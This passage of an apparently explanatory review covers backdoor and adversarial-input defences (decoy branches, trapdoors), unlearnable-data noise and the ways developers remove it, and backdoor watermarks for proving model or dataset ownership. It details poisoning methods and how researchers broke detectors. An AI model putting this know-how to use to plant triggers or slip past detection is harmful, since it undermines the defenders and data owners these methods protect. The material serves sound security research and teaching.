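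| CIFAR-100 | 75.2%, 96.2% | 62.5%, 39.3% | 74.4%, 0.01% |
| Traffic signs | 96.9%, 91.3% | 89.1%, 52.3% | 96.1%, 0.07% |

The decoy branch lowered clean accuracy by about one point. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, with a smaller network, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.4%. Training took about 27% longer than usual.

Some of the attack success rates are suspiciously low. A network that is 94% accurate on ten classes would put roughly 0.7% of the other classes' images in the target class through ordinary error, yet for several attacks on CIFAR-10 the rate was 0.00%. The main network has probably learned to avoid the target class when the trigger is present, which means it still responds to the trigger. *BackdoorBench* measures how many triggered images a model classifies correctly, but Zhu and colleagues did not use this measure. In one of their examples, the main network put a poisoned image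 in a wrong class with near certainty.

They also tested the defence on ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. At a 10% poisoning rate, it lowered the success rate of BadNets from 97–98% to below 1% in three vision transformers. Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points in the smallest model and changed by less than 0.3 points in the others. The test was easier than its size suggests because the researchers fine-tuned clean pretrained models and used only one simple attack. The branch was also less lightweight here, with half as many transformer blocks as the main network.

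The size of the branch was critical for more complex triggers. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with different branches. WaNet's trigger slightly warps the whole image.

| Attack | One block | Two blocks | Two blocks, no attention | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WaNet | 81.7% | 1.3% | 81.4% | 80.4% |
| Dynamic | 86.3% | 1.1% | 88.1% | 65.2% |

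A branch that is too small cannot learn the trigger reliably, but a larger one learns it so confidently that the weighting rule keeps giving the poisoned images to the main network. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the size based on the main network's architecture and adjusting it when new attacks appear. But a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate, so would not know that the branch needed adjusting.

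Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack on the shallow branch. They optimised triggers on a copy of the two-branch network to make them hard for that branch to learn. In the copy, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time through the main network and 55.6% through the shallow branch. But the triggers were hard to learn only for that particular network. When they trained a new network on the poisoned images with the full defence, its shallow branch still learned the triggers first, and the attack succeeded 0.01% of the time.

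This is encouraging, but the attack was modest, using three optimisation steps per image in each of ten passes. A different attack, which made poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network, had a success rate of 1.9%. The ordinary WaNet attack, which was not designed to defeat the branch, did far more damage when the branch was the wrong size.

### Trapdoors for adversarial inputs

Decoys can also protect a trained model from adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. The attacker does not need to change the training data. A common method starts with an ordinary image and repeatedly changes its pixels in the direction that most increases the model's score for the wrong class. This is like gradient descent in training, except that it changes the input instead of the parameters.

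*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) proposed giving an attacker's search for adversarial inputs something easy to find. For each class that needs protection, the defender plants a backdoor, called a trapdoor, that targets that class. In one version, the trigger is five small, faint squares of random colour.

The trapdoor's advantage is squared, like that of the larger feature in the two-number example. If the score for the wrong class rises five times as fast towards the trapdoor as in some natural direction, a step along the gradient also moves five times as far towards the trapdoor. The trapdoor therefore adds 25 times as much to the score as the natural direction does, or 25/26 of their combined increase. The attacker's search may never reproduce the coloured squares exactly, but the image it finds should affect the network in much the same way.

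To recognise such images, the defender averages the activity of the neurons just before the network's final layer over images that contain the trapdoor. This average is the trapdoor's signature. For each new input, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the signature and the activity that input produces, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The detector flags the input if the similarity is above a threshold.

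Shan and colleagues tested the detector against six methods of generating adversarial inputs, using digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and faces. With every class protected, it caught at least 94% of the adversarial inputs in each test while flagging 5% of ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by at most about one percentage point, even in the face recognition model, which had 1,283 trapdoors. The false alarms could still be a problem in practice, because if one input in 1,000 were adversarial, there would be about 50 false alarms for each attack.

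An attacker might try to avoid the trapdoors by searching for adversarial inputs on a model without them, but this rarely worked. Even when the attacker used the original clean model, at most 3% of the inputs they found also fooled the protected model.

The researchers also proved that an input is likely to succeed as an attack if the activity it produces inside the network closely resembles the trapdoor's. But the defence depends on every successful attack resembling the trapdoor, which they did not prove.

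Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, showed that an attacker who takes the detector into account can fool the classifier with inputs that don't resemble the trapdoor. Detection fell to 0%, although the changes to the images were no larger than the defence was supposed to handle. Breaking the defence took Carlini about two and a half hours from first inspecting the code.

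Shan and colleagues described Carlini's successful attacks in the final version of their paper. They proposed giving each class several trapdoors and having the detector use a random selection of neurons, which the defender could replace at any time. On handwritten digits, using a random 5% of the neurons reduced the success rate of one of Carlini's attacks from nearly 90% to about 40%. They called these results preliminary. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reported evading a version that randomly ignores some neurons, and Shan's team confirmed that the attack worked.

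### When the attack takes a harder route

All of these decoys depend on the attack being easier to learn or find than the alternatives. Anti-Backdoor Learning needs poisoned examples to be easier to learn than clean ones, the honeypot and the branch need the trigger to be easier to learn than the intended task, and a trapdoor needs to be easier to find than the model's natural weaknesses. An attacker can break this condition by settling for a fainter trigger, fewer poisoned examples or a longer search.

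Attackers who poison data have to choose their trigger before the defender trains the model. They can test triggers on a copy of the model, but Zhu and colleagues' test suggests that a trigger that is hard for one network to learn may be easy for another. An attacker who has access to the finished model can keep adjusting an adversarial input until it works. This attacker doesn't have to settle for the easiest solution, so a trapdoor offers little protection once the attacker knows to avoid it.

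Ordinary features can also satisfy the condition. With only 1% poison, Zhu and colleagues found that the trigger was harder to distinguish from easy clean features. The shallow branch absorbed some of those features along with the backdoor, and the main network's clean accuracy fell. A decoy selects for ease of learning, so it cannot tell whether an easy pattern came from an attacker or is something the designers want the model to use. (Some developers use add-on weights in a similar way, to absorb unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning.)

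## Data altered so that models cannot learn from it

People who post photographs online have little control over who trains models on them, because programs called web crawlers copy pages in bulk. One company collected more than three billion face images for its recognition models without consent, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues note in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2022). But before posting a photograph, its owner can add a faint pattern that predicts the image's label and that a network learns more easily than the picture's content. A network trained on such images learns the pattern and fails on new photographs, which don't have it.

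Researchers call such data unlearnable, and they call the method an availability attack because it aims to make the data unavailable for training. (This is unrelated to the availability of a feature in the toy datasets.) A backdoored network still learns the ordinary rule because most of its training images are unmarked. But if every training image has a pattern that matches its label, the network can fit the labels using the pattern, and training does little to teach it the ordinary rule.

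### Noise that lowers the training loss

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, found such patterns by optimisation. Each pixel of a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, between 0 and 255. The researchers let the noise change each value by at most 8, a limit that the field conventionally treats as invisible. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is 8/255, or about 3%. Their objective was

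min over θ, min over δ, of the average of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where x is an image, y its label, δ the noise and L the loss. The network f_θ is a surrogate, which the owner trains only to design the noise. An adversarial input changes an image to raise the loss, but here the network and the noise both lower it. The procedure alternates between them:

1. Train the surrogate for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
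2. Change each image slightly in the direction that lowers its loss, using x′ − α·sign(∇L), where x′ is the image with its noise and α is a step size. Cut back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original. Repeat this several times.
3. Return to the first step until the surrogate gets almost every image right. Then discard it and publish the altered images.

The first step has to be short because a fully trained surrogate would probably recognise the pictures by their content. The loss would then already be low, and the noise could reduce it only a little further.

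The method works because, as in the toy datasets, an example affects the weights less as its loss falls. Once the noise alone brings the loss close to zero, the picture's content has little further effect on training.

Huang and colleagues made two versions, one with different noise for each image and one with a single pattern for each class. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images after training on either clean or protected data. The clean-data figures differ slightly because each version had its own baseline, and the first ImageNet test used only a fifth of the images.

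| Dataset | Different noise for each image | One pattern per class |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (10 classes) | 96.0% → 8.2% | 96.0% → 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% → 19.9% | 95.0% → 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0% → 14.8% | 70.5% → 4.0% |
| ImageNet (100 classes) | 60.4% → 12.2% | 76.5% → 2.7% |

The data's owner does not need to know which network a stranger will train. Noise that the researchers designed with ResNet-18 also limited three other networks to between 13% and 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

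Random noise also works if every image in a class gets the same pattern, but the network learns something useful before it starts relying on the noise, so a developer can stop training after about 15 passes through the data and keep a usable model. Random noise that differed from image to image had no effect. Adversarial noise made separately for each image, which raises the loss instead of lowering it, also had no effect when Huang and colleagues optimised it for 20 steps, but Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) point out in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* that it works after 250.

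The researchers also tried the method on faces. They protected the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a training set, using noise they had designed on a separate set of celebrities. A network trained on this set identified clean photographs of the protected people 16% of the time and those of everyone else 86% of the time.

But many face recognition systems compare two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. On this task, the network still did well on the 50 protected people, because it had learned to compare faces from the other 10,525. The protection worked only when the researchers altered every face in the training set, which lowered the AUC from 0.998 to 0.532. Such a system can recognise people without training on their photographs, so altering only their own photographs gives them little protection.

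### Why a linear classifier can read the noise

Yu and colleagues looked for what the noise from four methods has in common by training a linear classifier to predict each image's label from its noise alone. The classifier fitted 100% of the labels for three of the methods, and 91.5% or 100% for the fourth, depending on the version. From the clean pictures, it fitted only 49.9%.

So the noise was linearly separable or nearly so, like the simplest feature in the toy datasets. A linear classifier can find a correlation between noise and label even when each image has its own noise. This corrects part of Huang and colleagues' explanation, which said that no explicit correlation exists in that case.

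To test whether linear separability was enough, Yu and colleagues made noise without a network. They drew random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, gave all the points near a corner the same label, and converted the points into faint image patterns. This took seconds for ImageNet, compared with dozens of hours for earlier methods, and the noise worked about as well. Liu and colleagues later measured an accuracy of 23.9% on CIFAR-10 after training on images with this kind of noise.

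A change too small to see can outweigh a whole picture because its effect adds up over many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. In a linear classifier, a feature's size affects both how fast its weight grows and how much that weight changes the output, so the feature's early influence depends on the sum of the squared changes. If every value changes by 8/255, that sum is 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The invisible pattern is therefore about as strong a signal to the classifier as one pixel turning from black to white, which changes three values by 1 each.

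Changing one pixel per image is enough to disrupt training. The one-pixel shortcut alters the same pixel in the same way in every image of a class. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on such images classified only 15.4% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The change is far larger than 8/255, but it affects only one of an image's 1,024 pixels.

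Liu and colleagues' own method, PIL, uses a linear classifier to design the noise. It first trains the classifier on the clean images, then searches for noise δ that minimises

λ·C(δ, y) + (1 − λ)·U(x − δ)

where λ is 0.9, and publishes x − δ. The first term, C, is low when the classifier assigns the noise on its own to the image's class. The second, U, is low when the classifier gives every class the same probability for the published image. Subtracting noise that looks like a horse to the linear classifier hides some of the horse and leaves a pattern that predicts the label "horse".

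PIL took about 40 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 27 minutes for Huang and colleagues' method. PIL lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.1% to 12.8%. To confirm that the network relied on the noise, Liu and colleagues added noise from randomly chosen training images to clean test photographs. The network gave the label that matched the noise 96.4% of the time, whatever the photograph showed.

They suggest that unlearnable data work in general by making a deep network behave more like a linear one. As evidence, they show that networks trained on half-protected data lose more accuracy when an attacker changes the test images by one step along the gradient. This evidence is indirect, because a network can become more vulnerable to such attacks for other reasons.

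Noise that is not linearly separable can also prevent learning. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested autoregressive noise, in which a rule computes each value from its neighbours. A linear classifier could fit only 39.6% of the labels from this noise, compared with 53.9% from clean images. Yet ResNet-18 trained on images with the noise scored 13.8%. A small two-layer convolutional network can separate the noise because its filters compare neighbouring pixels. The noise therefore has to be easy to separate for the kind of network that will train on it, but not necessarily for a linear classifier.

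### Protecting text and artwork from crawlers

These methods are meant to make copied data useless for training, but they do not stop a crawler from copying it. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys them alongside methods for keeping crawlers out, such as CAPTCHAs that are easy for people and hard for machines. A website can replace a CAPTCHA that bots have learned to solve, but an owner cannot change a photograph that someone has already copied.

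Text is harder to protect than images because protecting it means adding or replacing words, which a reader or a simple filter may notice. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect images together with their captions. It optimises faint image noise and a text trigger jointly, so that a model learns to match the noise with the trigger instead of the picture with its description. Another method, T2UE, generates image noise from a text description, so owners can protect private photographs without handing them over.

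Image generators can imitate an artist's style after training on a few examples. Glaze alters images to disguise the artist's style, and Nightshade disrupts the link between a word and matching pictures. Both tools have the same aim as unlearnable data, but a generator has no class label for a shortcut to predict, so the explanation based on linear separability does not apply directly.

Most of these methods have been tested only in the laboratory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list 48 methods for unlearnable data and credit only three with an evaluation on systems or people outside the researchers' control. Two of the three, including Glaze, target image generators.

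### Compression, adversarial training and projection

A developer who collects protected images can remove much of the protective noise by compressing them as JPEGs before training, because JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice. Liu and colleagues compressed images protected by eight methods, including their own. At quality 90, which is light compression, networks trained on the compressed images scored between 12% and 67%. At quality 10, they scored between 74.6% and 83.4%, compared with 83.9% for clean images compressed the same way.

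Some kinds of noise are even easier to remove. Liu and colleagues converted images with Huang and colleagues' noise to grey, and a network trained on them scored 89.2%, about the same as one trained on clean grey images. Liu and colleagues' own noise still worked after the conversion, limiting accuracy to 17.0%.

Adversarial training takes more computation. Before each update, the developer changes the training images, within a limit, to raise the loss as much as possible, then trains on the changed images. If the limit is 8/255, these changes can cancel noise of the same size, so the noise no longer reliably predicts the label. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy on their protected data to 79%.

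*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responded by designing the noise to withstand adversarial training, the developer's countermeasure. Its min-min-max objective adds a third part, in which a simulated adversary changes the image to raise the loss as much as possible, and the noise must still keep the loss low. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues changed some settings of adversarial training and reached 87.1% accuracy on data protected this way.

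They also proposed a much cheaper attack called orthogonal projection. The developer trains a linear classifier on the protected images, which gives one set of weights for each class. If all images in a class share a pattern, the weights closely resemble it. The developer then removes from every image whatever lies along those directions:

X′ = X − QQᵀX

where the columns of X are the images and those of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the weights. For CIFAR-10, this removes 10 of the 3,072 dimensions. The table shows the test accuracy of ResNet-18 after each treatment.

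| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per class | 14.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% |
| Error-minimising noise, different for each image | 24.6% | 85.6% | 65.2% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 25.8% | 86.2% | 88.0% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 26.9% | 87.1% | 25.8% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
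| Adversarial noise | 8.0% | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.4% | 11.8% | 87.9% |
| One-pixel shortcut with error-minimising noise | 20.1% | 12.2% | 39.4% |

Adversarial training failed only against the two one-pixel versions, because a limit of 8/255 is too small to cancel a large change to one pixel. Projection removes that pixel easily, but fails when a linear classifier cannot separate the noise from the picture. The combination in the last row resisted both attacks best. Still, the owner has to choose the noise once, while a developer can try several treatments and compare them on a small set of clean images.

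Liu and colleagues argue that forcing a developer to use adversarial training is a practical success, since it takes far more computation and still lowers accuracy somewhat. In their tests, adversarial training reached 79.3% accuracy on PIL data with a limit of 8/255 and 83.4% with a limit of 4/255, compared with 92.1% for ordinary training on clean data. The argument is reasonable for a developer who has clean images elsewhere. But compression takes almost no computation, and at quality 10 it raised accuracy on PIL data to 76.7%.

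### Useful features behind a low score

A network with a low test score may still have learned something about the pictures. To test this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on protected data and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean images, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with Waterbirds. A baseline network, whose other layers were random, reached 36.0% after the same retraining.

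The new layer's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points above the baseline for six of the eleven protected datasets. With adversarial noise, it reached 70.0%, although the original network had scored worse than guessing. This noise consists of features that networks use to recognise other classes, so the original network had still learned real features but linked them to the wrong labels. With one error-minimising pattern per class, the new layer reached only 34.1%, slightly worse than with random features.

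These are the best results from any point in training. For random patterns shared by each class, the useful features appeared in the first few passes and later disappeared, so a developer would have to save early copies of the network.

The 70.0% is less impressive if the goal is to build a classifier. Liu and colleagues reached 68.8% by training an ordinary ResNet-18 on only 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The training settings differed, but the comparison suggests that a developer with enough clean images to recover the features would gain little from the protected ones. The result matters more for privacy, because an owner cannot conclude from a low test score that a model contains no information about their pictures.

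### Pretrained models

The early studies trained networks from random starting weights. A pretrained model can already recognise many objects, so it may not rely on the shortcut. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. After fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 84.1%. The table compares its accuracy after fine-tuning on protected images with that of networks trained from scratch.

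| Protection | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.2% | 74.5% |
| Transferable noise (TUE) | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 13.5% | 54.2% |
| Game-based noise (GUE) | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| BAIT, Li and colleagues' method | 10.2% | 14.4% |

The first three are standard methods, and the pretrained model overcame much of their protection. With transferable noise, the model came within 1.4 points of its score on clean data. Game-based noise still worked well against this model, but not against a larger pretrained network, ResNet-50, which scored 71.4%. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, accuracy fell steadily, which is good evidence that pretraining caused the difference.

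The pretrained model's 84.1% accuracy on clean data is unusually low. Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained from scratch, reached about 95%. The low learning rate may explain the gap, or the use of a network designed for larger images. A developer who wanted the best CIFAR-10 classifier would not have chosen this setup, so the exact accuracies may not apply to better-tuned models.

Wang, Ni and colleagues found the same weakness in a setup where pretrained models scored over 90% on clean data. They divided ResNet-18 into four blocks of layers and froze some blocks during fine-tuning. With the first two blocks frozen, the model scored 64.9% on data with error-minimising noise and 79.3% on data with autoregressive noise. With the last two frozen instead, it scored 43.2% and 12.4%. They argue that pretrained early layers respond to the structure of natural images and pass on little of the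 noise, but adapt to the noise if training can change them. To fix the weakness, they propose designing noise that the early layers process like natural features.

BAIT takes a different approach. Error-minimising noise only has to make the correct label easier to predict, and a pretrained model can already do that from the picture. BAIT instead trains the noise to override the picture:

min over δ of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δⱼ), j), where θ minimises L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), i)

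Here xᵢ is an image from class i, and δⱼ is the noise for a different class j. In one step, the surrogate learns to answer "horse" for a horse image with horse noise. In the next, the method adds dog noise to the horse image and adjusts the noise until the surrogate answers "dog". The method starts with wrong classes that the surrogate easily confuses with the right one and moves on to the least similar ones. The owner then publishes each image with the noise for its own class, so the labels look correct.

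A pretrained surrogate was not enough by itself. When Li and colleagues added one to three older methods, models trained on the protected data still reached accuracies of 56.1% to 82.7%. BAIT also did better than the older methods on harder datasets, but protected them less completely. On CIFAR-100, the pretrained model scored 20.8% after training on BAIT's protected data, compared with 55.7% after training on clean data and 1% for guessing.

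JPEG compression at quality 20 raised accuracy on BAIT data to only 27.5%, but quality 10 raised it to 68.1%, close to the 74.0% for clean images. Li and colleagues point out that compression at quality 10 visibly damages the images. BAIT uses one pattern per class. Projection was most successful at removing this kind of pattern from other data, so it would be an obvious attack to try.

### When only some of the data are protected

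A crawler collects images from many people, most of whom have not protected their images. Huang and colleagues therefore protected only part of CIFAR-10 and compared a network trained on all the images with one trained on only the unprotected images. The table shows the results for noise that differs from image to image.

| Share of images protected | Trained on the clean part alone | Trained on all images |
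|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| 40% | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| 60% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| 100% | – | 19.9% |

The clean images account for nearly all of the accuracy in the last column, and the protected ones add at most 2.6 points. So even when some people don't protect their images, an owner who only wants to keep a model from benefiting from their pictures largely succeeds, but one who hopes to make the whole model fail does not.

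Liu and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Suppose a share α of the images is protected, and let L_c and L_u be the average losses on the clean and the protected images. To a first approximation, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the clean loss by

−η∇L_c · [α∇L_u + (1 − α)∇L_c]

If the two gradients are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and the change is −η(1 − α)‖∇L_c‖². The protected images then slow learning from the clean ones but do not misdirect it. With 80% of the images protected, each step makes a fifth of the usual progress. This result requires the gradients to stay perpendicular throughout training, which Liu and colleagues assume in the proof and support with measurements.

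An owner can protect a whole class even when the rest of the data are clean. Huang and colleagues protected only the birds in CIFAR-10. When the protected birds all shared one pattern, the trained network misclassified nearly all clean birds, but its accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. A person who protects every photograph of themselves is in the same position, provided that nobody else has posted an unprotected one.

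In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to make protected images harm training even when mixed with clean ones. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given distribution, and it is above zero when some inputs could belong to more than one class. The researchers estimated it by converting images into features with a ResNet-18 and looking at the labels of similar images. They then changed each image, within the limit of 8/255, so that the classes overlapped more in this feature space. On CIFAR-10, this raised the estimated Bayes error from 5.7% to 24.5%.

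A network trained on only the clean half of CIFAR-10 scored 91.2%. Adding the other half, protected with Huang and colleagues' noise, raised accuracy to 92.5%, but protecting that half with the new noise instead lowered accuracy to 69.7%. So Liu and colleagues' claim that protecting part of a dataset cannot substantially reduce accuracy does not hold for every method. The new noise makes pictures from different classes look alike to a network, so the clean and protected images probably no longer give perpendicular gradients.

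This protection depends on the developer not noticing it. A developer who finds and deletes the altered images gets back to 91.2% accuracy. Besides withholding the owner's data, the protection damages what the model learns from other people's pictures, including those of people who agreed to their use.

When all the images are protected, the method is weaker than others, and the trained model reaches 28.1% accuracy. Adversarial training raises this to 74.5%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say this is 21.5 points below training on the original data, a drop that makes the model largely unusable. However, adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean data, by about 7 points in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' tests, so the noise probably accounts for only part of the 21.5-point drop.

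### Shallow protection and certified bounds

"Provably" in that title refers to a narrow guarantee. Zhang, Sun and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, their procedure never lowers the estimated Bayes error. They also show that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of examples grows, but the bound worsens rapidly with the number of dimensions, so it is little help with images. People can still recognise the altered pictures, so a classifier with a low error rate must exist. The guarantee does not limit the accuracy of a network that a developer trains.

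Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 works on unlearnable data and on machine unlearning, which tries to remove information from a model after training. They argue that both fields often achieve only shallow protection. A model may do badly on the protected material until a small change to its parameters brings the knowledge back. A better test would also examine models with slightly different parameters.

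Researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 with one class protected by error-minimising noise. The network did badly on clean pictures of that class, but machine unlearning removed further information about the class, so the network had evidently learned something from the protected images. The researchers then searched for nearby parameters that would restore accuracy on the class. After this search, most of the unlearned networks differed clearly from one retrained without the protected images, even though the unlearning had seemed to work.

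Certified learnability aims to give data owners a firmer guarantee. The method starts with a model trained on the protected data and tests versions of it with randomly altered parameters. From these tests, it calculates an upper bound on clean-data accuracy that holds with high probability for models in a region around the trained model.

Suppose a certificate states that 90% of the models in a region have an accuracy below 30%. A developer may still find one of the other 10%, or train a model outside the region, which could happen by starting from pretrained weights, compressing the images or adding clean data. Zhang, Xia and colleagues likewise object that an owner cannot force a stranger's training to end in the certified region. They add that the bounds can be loose and significantly underestimate the accuracy a model can achieve. For an owner, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate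 because it makes the data look safer than they are.

The review's own guarantees limit how much knowledge small parameter changes can restore, but they apply to models that have gone through certified unlearning. They therefore require the cooperation of whoever holds the model, which an owner is unlikely to get from someone who trained on copied images without asking. (Other owners plant marks that help them prove later that a model used their data.)

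## Triggers planted by owners to prove ownership or enforce safety

An owner who cannot stop strangers from copying a model or training on a dataset can plant a backdoor as a watermark to help prove the copying or training later. If a suspect model responds to the secret trigger, it was probably copied from the owner's model or trained on the owner's data. The owner can check this by querying the model, without seeing its parameters.

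### A secret test for a model

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, collected 100 abstract images and assigned each one a random class, such as "automobile". They trained ResNet-18 networks on these images together with the ordinary training data. These networks gave the assigned class for all 100 images. Networks trained only on the ordinary data matched 7 of the assigned classes on CIFAR-10, 1 on CIFAR-100 and none on ImageNet. Adding the abstract images to the training data changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than half a percentage point.

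A thief would probably fine-tune the stolen model, so the researchers trained marked networks further and tested them again. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes.

| Marked network trained on | Then trained further on | Answers that still match | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 100% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 72% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 62% | 1% |
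| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 24% | 0.1% |

Even the last figure is far above chance. As with the backdoors in pretraining text, the mark probably lasts because the new training data contain nothing like the trigger. Marks that the researchers added to an already trained network were easier to remove. The tests in the last three rows also require access to the thief's network, which an owner may not have. A network retrained for a new task outputs new classes, so the researchers had to reattach the original output layer before testing it.

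A fraudster could claim somebody else's model by sending it 100 random images, recording its answers and presenting them as a secret mark. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a timestamped commitment, which is an encoded version of the images and labels, before using the mark in a dispute. Nobody can read the images and labels from the commitment, and the owner cannot change them afterwards.

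An owner who proves ownership in public can't reuse the secret images revealed as proof, since a thief can then retrain the model on them. The owner can plant several sets of images and reveal one per dispute, but planting too many lowers the model's accuracy. Adi and colleagues also sketch a proof that reveals nothing about the remaining images, but they leave an efficient version as an open problem.

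A thief can also copy a model without taking its parameters, by training a new network to imitate its answers to ordinary queries. The trigger images are unlikely to be among those queries, so the copy doesn't learn the mark. Asokan's *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy* lists this as a weakness of marks planted during training.

### How many matches are enough

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and an owner's 30 trigger images all have the target answer "bird". A suspicious model answers "bird" to 12 of them. If an innocent model gives this answer with probability p each time, independently, the probability of at least 12 matches is

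P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(30, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(30−k), summed over k from 12 to 30

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 30 images. With ten classes, it is tempting to set p to 10%. The probability is then about 0.000015, which looks like proof. The result is very different if innocent models tend to answer "bird" more often.

| How often an innocent model gives the target answer | Probability of 12 or more matches | Matches needed for a probability below 0.001 |
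|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000015 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.0095 | 14 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 18 |

At a rate of 30%, about one innocent model in six would match at least 12 times. A rate this high is plausible if the trigger resembles feathers, or if the model tends to label unfamiliar pictures as birds. The natural triggers in ordinary classifiers are an extreme case. The answers may also not be independent, because if all 30 images carry the same pattern, a model that associates it with birds will probably label most of them as birds.

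One solution, used by Adi and colleagues, is to draw a separate target label at random for each trigger image. Any model that wasn't copied from the owner's then has only a 10% chance of matching each label, even if it labels every image "bird", because the labels are drawn independently of the model.

The other solution is to send the same queries to control models that resemble the suspect but are known to be innocent. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) points out that an innocent model is hardest to clear when its training data closely resemble the owner's without overlapping.

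A few control models don't provide much certainty. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a paper on testing for memorised text, gives a limit that also applies here. Ranking a suspect against N controls cannot guarantee a false-accusation rate below 1/(N + 1). An owner who relied on ranking alone would need 999 controls to guarantee a rate of one in a thousand.

Owners can learn more from each unmarked control model by counting how many of its answers are false matches, but then they have to allow for sampling error. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which tests language models, found no false matches in 100 queries to each of three unmarked models. With 95% confidence, this shows only that a model's false-match rate is below about 3%. Pooling the 300 queries would lower the limit to about 1%, but the paper rejects pooling because that would assume all three models have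 the same rate.

*CertClaim* (2026), which checks whether a coding service runs the model it advertises, requires the limit on false accusations to hold for every permitted way of running the model, not just on average.

These precautions assume an honest accuser. Asokan describes how a dishonest one can frame the developer of an independent model. The accuser alters images so that they fool many different networks into the same wrong answers, then publishes a timestamped commitment to them. A model that a competitor releases later gives the same wrong answers. The commitment doesn't prevent this, because the accuser did choose the images before the model's release, and the labels only appear to be random.

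A judge could generate the triggers or check how the owner made them, but Asokan notes that generating them would create a bottleneck and checking the owner's method would take a lot of resources. Developers could also train their models to resist such images, though this would make the models somewhat less accurate. Control models should also help, since images that fool many networks would probably fool the controls.

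### Marks that show which data a model used

A dataset owner has less control than a model owner because someone else trains the model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, used ordinary backdoor attacks. They added a visible pattern or a faint overlay to 10% of the images and gave those images a target label.

The ownership test measured the probability that a suspect model gave to the target class on 100 images from other classes, with and without the trigger. A paired t-test then checked whether the trigger raised this probability by more than 0.2 on average. For models trained on marked CIFAR-10 or ImageNet data, the rise was between 0.72 and 0.99, and the p-value was at most about 10⁻²³. For models not trained on marked data, the rise was close to zero and the p-value was 1. The marks lowered accuracy on clean images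 by less than two percentage points.

The trigger does not have to work every time. If the model gives the target class a probability of at most 5% on unmarked images, Li and colleagues' formula implies that the trigger needs to work on only about a third of the 100 images for the test to succeed at the usual 5% significance level. After they fine-tuned the final layers of marked networks on clean data, the trigger still worked more than 60% of the time in the worst case. This was a mild attempt to remove the trigger, because it left the earlier layers unchanged.

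The test is weaker when a model returns only labels, with p-values as high as 0.018 for stolen ImageNet models. This version of the test ranks the numbers assigned to the classes, so Li and colleagues recommend choosing a target class near the middle of the list. Since class numbers are arbitrary, counting how often the predicted label matches the target would make more sense.

A more serious weakness is that defences against attackers' triggers also work against triggers planted by owners. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags examples that a network learns unusually fast, found the marked images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not the marked examples in text or graph datasets.

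Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, object that nobody had proved that innocent models satisfy the assumptions of such tests. An innocent model might respond to the trigger, and the threshold of 0.2 has no particular justification. Their own method uses random labels:

1. The owner generates "keys", which are images of random pixels, each with a random label.
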